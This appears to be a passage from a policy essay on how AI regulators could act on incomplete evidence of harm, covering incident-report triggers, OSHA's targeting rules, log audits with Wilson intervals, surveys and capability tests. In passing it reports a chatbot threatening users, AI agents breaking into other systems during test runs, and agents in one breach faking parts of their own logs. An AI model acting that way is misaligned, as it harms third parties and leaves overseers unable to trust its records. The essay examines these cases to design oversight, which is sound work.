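The first reason to act on accumulated evidence is that people can know little about AI risks in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. Insurers can use past accidents to price car insurance, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

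In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they say restricting AI because of anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than restricting it because of demonstrated harm. One of their examples is encryption software, which the US government once tried to restrict because it could help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

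California's SB 53 is meant to supply some of the missing evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law lets frontier AI companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies check the companies' claims. The Carnegie study recommends that California also make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

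Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence of harm is missing partly because companies control it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later see the record. Harms that are hard to measure also leave less evidence.

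Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a ban, but consider it a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner.

Their argument doesn't show that the hidden harm is large, so it can't by itself justify a restriction. The two camps also agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, since Narayanan and Kapoor include compulsory incident reporting among policies that would help however AI develops. They disagree mainly about what to do while evidence is still being gathered. Narayanan and Kapoor would invest in society's ability to withstand harm, for example by improving the cyber defences of hospitals and schools.

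Some companies fear that reporting duties will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. But under an automatic trigger, a high enough count of reported incidents leads to restrictions whether or not policymakers are persuaded, so companies have more reason to keep the count low.

None of the AI reporting laws in the EU, California or New York appears to contain such a trigger. Mengesha and colleagues say that reports under the EU's rules lead to individual investigations. The numbers in California's SB 53 refer to the size of a model or the severity of an event. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, so a hundred incidents that killed one person each would not reach it.

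In his message vetoing an earlier and stricter bill, Governor Gavin Newsom said he wanted AI rules to rest on empirical evidence. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

### How OSHA chooses workplaces to inspect

The US workplace regulator, OSHA, has run a trigger rule based on self-reported harm for years. It covers workplaces outside construction with at least 20 employees. Employers send in a yearly summary of their injuries and of the hours their staff worked. OSHA uses these to calculate the rate of injuries that led to days off, restricted work or a transfer to another job. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), the current directive, sets out four lists of workplaces to inspect:

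- workplaces with high injury rates in 2023
- workplaces whose rate was at least twice the private-sector average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023
- a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates
- a random sample of workplaces that failed to send the summary.

The two random samples guard against underreporting. OSHA inspects a sample of low-rate workplaces to check that their data are reliable, and a sample of non-filers so that employers can't avoid inspection by not filing. Inspectors read three years of injury records at each workplace. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, low-rate workplaces received only a records check and a walk-through under the previous directive. The current directive calls for comprehensive inspections, with no exception for low-rate workplaces.

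A high rate leads to an inspection rather than a penalty, so an employer with a misleadingly high rate loses some time but isn't punished for it. OSHA carried out 652 inspections under the programme between April 2023 and December 2024. Inspectors found more violations per visit than in OSHA's other planned inspections outside construction, but about the same number of serious ones. OSHA doesn't give separate results for the four lists, so it's unclear whether selecting workplaces by injury rate explains the difference.

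Inspecting workplaces that don't file is a weak defence against non-filing in practice. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that an average of 59% of workplaces failed to send their required summaries between 2016 and 2020, and that OSHA could not tell whether a particular workplace had to file. Even if OSHA had spent all 652 inspections on non-filers, it would have reached only about 1 in 380 of the non-filers that GAO's estimates imply for 2018. State agencies inspect some of these workplaces under their own programmes, which raises the chance of inspection, but an employer with a bad record would still often do better by not filing.

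OSHA also cites employers for not filing. After it sent more reminders and began looking for non-filers nationwide, more employers filed, and citations rose from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022, according to GAO. But according to OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Non-Responder Enforcement Program* (2026), staff compare the list of likely non-filers each week only with workplaces where an inspection is already open. This search misses non-filers that OSHA isn't inspecting for another reason.

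The data are also old. The directive took effect in May 2025 and runs for two years, so OSHA could inspect a workplace in 2027 because of its injury rate in 2023. This delay matters less for a factory that still uses the same machines than it would for an AI model, which its developer may have replaced several times by then.

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than workplaces, so a regulator could keep a complete list of them and notice when one failed to file. This would be harder for the many businesses that run AI agents.

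### Lower thresholds and single severe events

If reaching a certain number of reports only starts an investigation, legislators can set that number low. If 6% of events are reported, the second report arrives after about 33 events on average, and the tenth after about 167. Lowering the trigger from ten reports to two therefore cuts the average harm before an investigation by four fifths, and this holds whatever share of events is reported.

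A low threshold produces more false alarms. A harmless product that receives an average of five mistaken reports a year would reach a threshold of two reports in 96% of years, and a threshold of ten in 3%. The regulator therefore needs enough staff to dismiss most cases quickly, as the European Medicines Agency does with potential drug signals. It also needs the power to demand records, because otherwise its investigators may learn no more than the reports contained. Even a threshold of one report has no effect if a company reports nothing.

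A single severe event could also serve as the trigger. People usually report severe harm more often than mild harm, and a regulator can check other records for deaths. But if each event has a probability *p* of being reported, the first report still takes an average of 1 ÷ *p* events, which is 2 at a 50% reporting rate, 17 at 6% and 100 at 1%. If ten severe events happen, the chance that the regulator hears of none is 54% at a 6% reporting rate and 0.1% at 50%.

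This trigger suits events that almost never happen without the product, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. It is less suited to suicides among chatbot users. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, so one death can justify an investigation but is weak evidence of the product's overall effect.

A trigger rule also has to lead to an effective response. OSHA requires employers to report every hospital stay due to a work injury, but the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General found that OSHA had only limited assurance that employers then fixed the hazards properly.

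### Auditing developers' logs

Random audits come closest to solving the main problem, because they can measure the share of incidents that get reported. SB 53 currently does little to ensure such audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

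Suppose auditors review a random tenth of a developer's logs from one year and find 40 reportable events. They then check the regulator's files and find that the developer reported 10 of them, so the estimated reported share is 25%.

Because 40 is a small number, the true share could be quite different. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions in small samples, gives the interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

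Here *p* is the estimate of 0.25, *n* is the 40 events found, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 14% to 40%.

If the regulator received 100 reports from this developer during the year, the corrected count is 100 ÷ 0.25, or 400 events. The interval for the reported share turns this into anything from about 250 to 700. A larger audit would narrow the range:

| Events found | Already reported | 95% interval for the reported share | Events implied by 100 reports |
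|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 14% to 40% | 250 to 700 |
| 160 | 40 | 19% to 32% | 310 to 530 |
| 400 | 100 | 21% to 29% | 340 to 480 |

Even the smallest audit gives a much narrower range than the 560 to 5,000 events implied by the middle half of the drug studies.

But a range of 250 to 700 doesn't show whether the developer has passed a trigger of 500 events, so the law would have to specify which figure counts. If the law used the lower limit of 250, the regulator would act only when it was nearly sure that the trigger had been passed. If the law used the upper limit of 700, the regulator would act unless the developer could show that there had been less harm.

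Using the corrected count also changes what a company gains by hiding events. Suppose the developer had reported 40 of its 400 events instead of 100, and the auditors found that it had reported 4 of the 40 events in their sample. The estimated share reported would be 10%, and the corrected count would still be 400. The interval would now run from about 170 to 1,000, so a rule that used the upper limit would treat the developer more harshly for reporting less.

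The regulator can estimate the total number of events that show up in logs without using the reports. If an audit of a tenth of the logs finds 40 events, the estimated total is about 400, with a 95% range of roughly 290 to 540, which is narrower than the range from the corrected count. The reported share is still useful for interpreting reports that arrive between audits, provided the company's reporting habits haven't changed.

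At the rate Anthropic's first search found break-ins, about one in 23,500 test runs, auditors would have to cover about 940,000 runs to find 40 events. Software can do most of the reading, as Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts showed. Auditors could read every log that the software flags and a small random sample of the rest. But if they read one unflagged log in a thousand, each event they find there counts as a thousand in the estimate, so a single discovery could greatly change it.

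The interval also accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that the 40 events are independent. If one faulty test produced 15 of them, the audit contains less information than 40 independent events would. Reviewers can also miss events. If they found all 10 reported events but only half of the unreported ones, the sample actually contained 70 events, of which 14% were reported.

OSHA's experience suggests other ways audits can fail to catch underreporting. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) examined the agency's audits of employers' injury records. Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy* reports that OSHA audited about 250 of some 130,000 high-hazard workplaces a year and did not routinely interview workers, the only source of information other than the employer. EHS Today's *OSHA*, which covers the same findings, adds that audits took place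 about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left.

AI auditors would have the same difficulty if they used only a developer's own logs, especially since the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of theirs. They should compare the logs with records held elsewhere, such as those of the websites an agent visited. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the businesses running agents keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools an agent used, so that the causes of known incidents can be found. An audit of the reported share needs such records for ordinary runs as well, which means keeping and reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

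Logs don't show what users do after closing the chatbot. Audits could therefore work well for detecting agents that break into systems but badly for detecting medical advice that leads someone to skip treatment.

### Exposure data and surveys

A duty to publish exposure data would let regulators use rates instead of raw counts. Developers already count their users, so the duty would add little burden beyond revealing some commercially sensitive numbers.

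The law would have to define exposure carefully. If a company added its chatbot to a search page and conversations rose tenfold without more harm, harm per conversation would fall by 90%, though nobody in danger would be safer. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template that avoids this by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. For self-harm, they count only conversations in which users seek support about it.

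Surveys can find harm that was never reported to a company or regulator, as Britain's household survey does for work injuries. Exposure data cannot correct for those missing reports. Suppose a survey asks a random sample of 10,000 chatbot users whether they experienced a particular harm in the past year. If 1 user in 1,000 did, about ten people should say yes, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 18. That is precise enough to show whether the problem is common. For a harm that affects one user in a million, the same survey would almost certainly find nobody.

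Mistaken answers also matter more for rare harms. If 1 in 1,000 unharmed users wrongly said yes, the survey would count about twenty victims instead of ten. A survey-based trigger would therefore suit common harms that people recognize, such as scams, but a yearly survey could be many months behind events.

### Several reporting channels

Different people see different incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine US industries. They found that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. At least ten systems besides the main one supply reports of wildlife strikes. Air traffic staff provided 7% of those reports and added details to another 7%.

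CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes something similar for AI, with compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and an open channel for the public and journalists. It also wants an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

If three channels each received 10% of events independently, together they would receive 27%. The overlap between them could also help regulators estimate the total number of events. But if all three relied on the same newspapers, together they would receive almost nothing that one channel alone would miss.

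A new reporting channel could set off a trend trigger just by adding reports. Regulators can avoid this by counting each channel separately, and they would need to match duplicate reports in any case.

Wei and Heim warn that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are less candid when a report could lead to a fine. A regulator could protect candour by excluding voluntary reports from the trigger. The trigger would then omit some of the regulator's best information, although auditors could still use the reports to decide where to look.

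### Triggers based on capability tests

Some dangers may give no warning through smaller incidents. Casper and colleagues point out that the Challenger space shuttle flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. No earlier explosion had gone unreported, but engineers could still learn little from nine successes, which were compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of failure as high as 28% per flight.

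A rule triggered by a model's capabilities can apply before any harm occurs. For example, a law could require extra safeguards once a model can break into well-defended computer systems without help. The share of incidents that get reported then has no effect on when the rule applies, and a regulator can act before the model is released.

However, having a capability is not the same as causing harm. Software that finds security flaws helps attackers, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders have used powerful tools like this for years to fix flaws first. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite research that found many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured models' general capability. Wei and Heim add that some abilities may be discovered only after release.

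Capability triggers can also suffer from underreporting if developers run the tests, because they may try less hard to bring out a dangerous ability or may keep an unfavourable result to themselves. A regulator would need to run some tests itself or have independent evaluators do so. Casper and colleagues defend using computing power and cost as rough substitutes until governments can do this well, at least for deciding who has to register or file documents, where a mistake mainly leads to unnecessary paperwork.

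A trigger rule could require stronger evidence for more severe consequences. A test result could require a developer to accept log audits and publish exposure data, while a restriction would apply only if those audits found harm. This would meet much of the demand for evidence without relying on companies to volunteer it. It would not work for a danger whose first incident could be catastrophic. In that case, a legislature has to decide whether a test result alone justifies a restriction, and Kapoor and Narayanan's higher standard for acting on anticipated harm applies in full.
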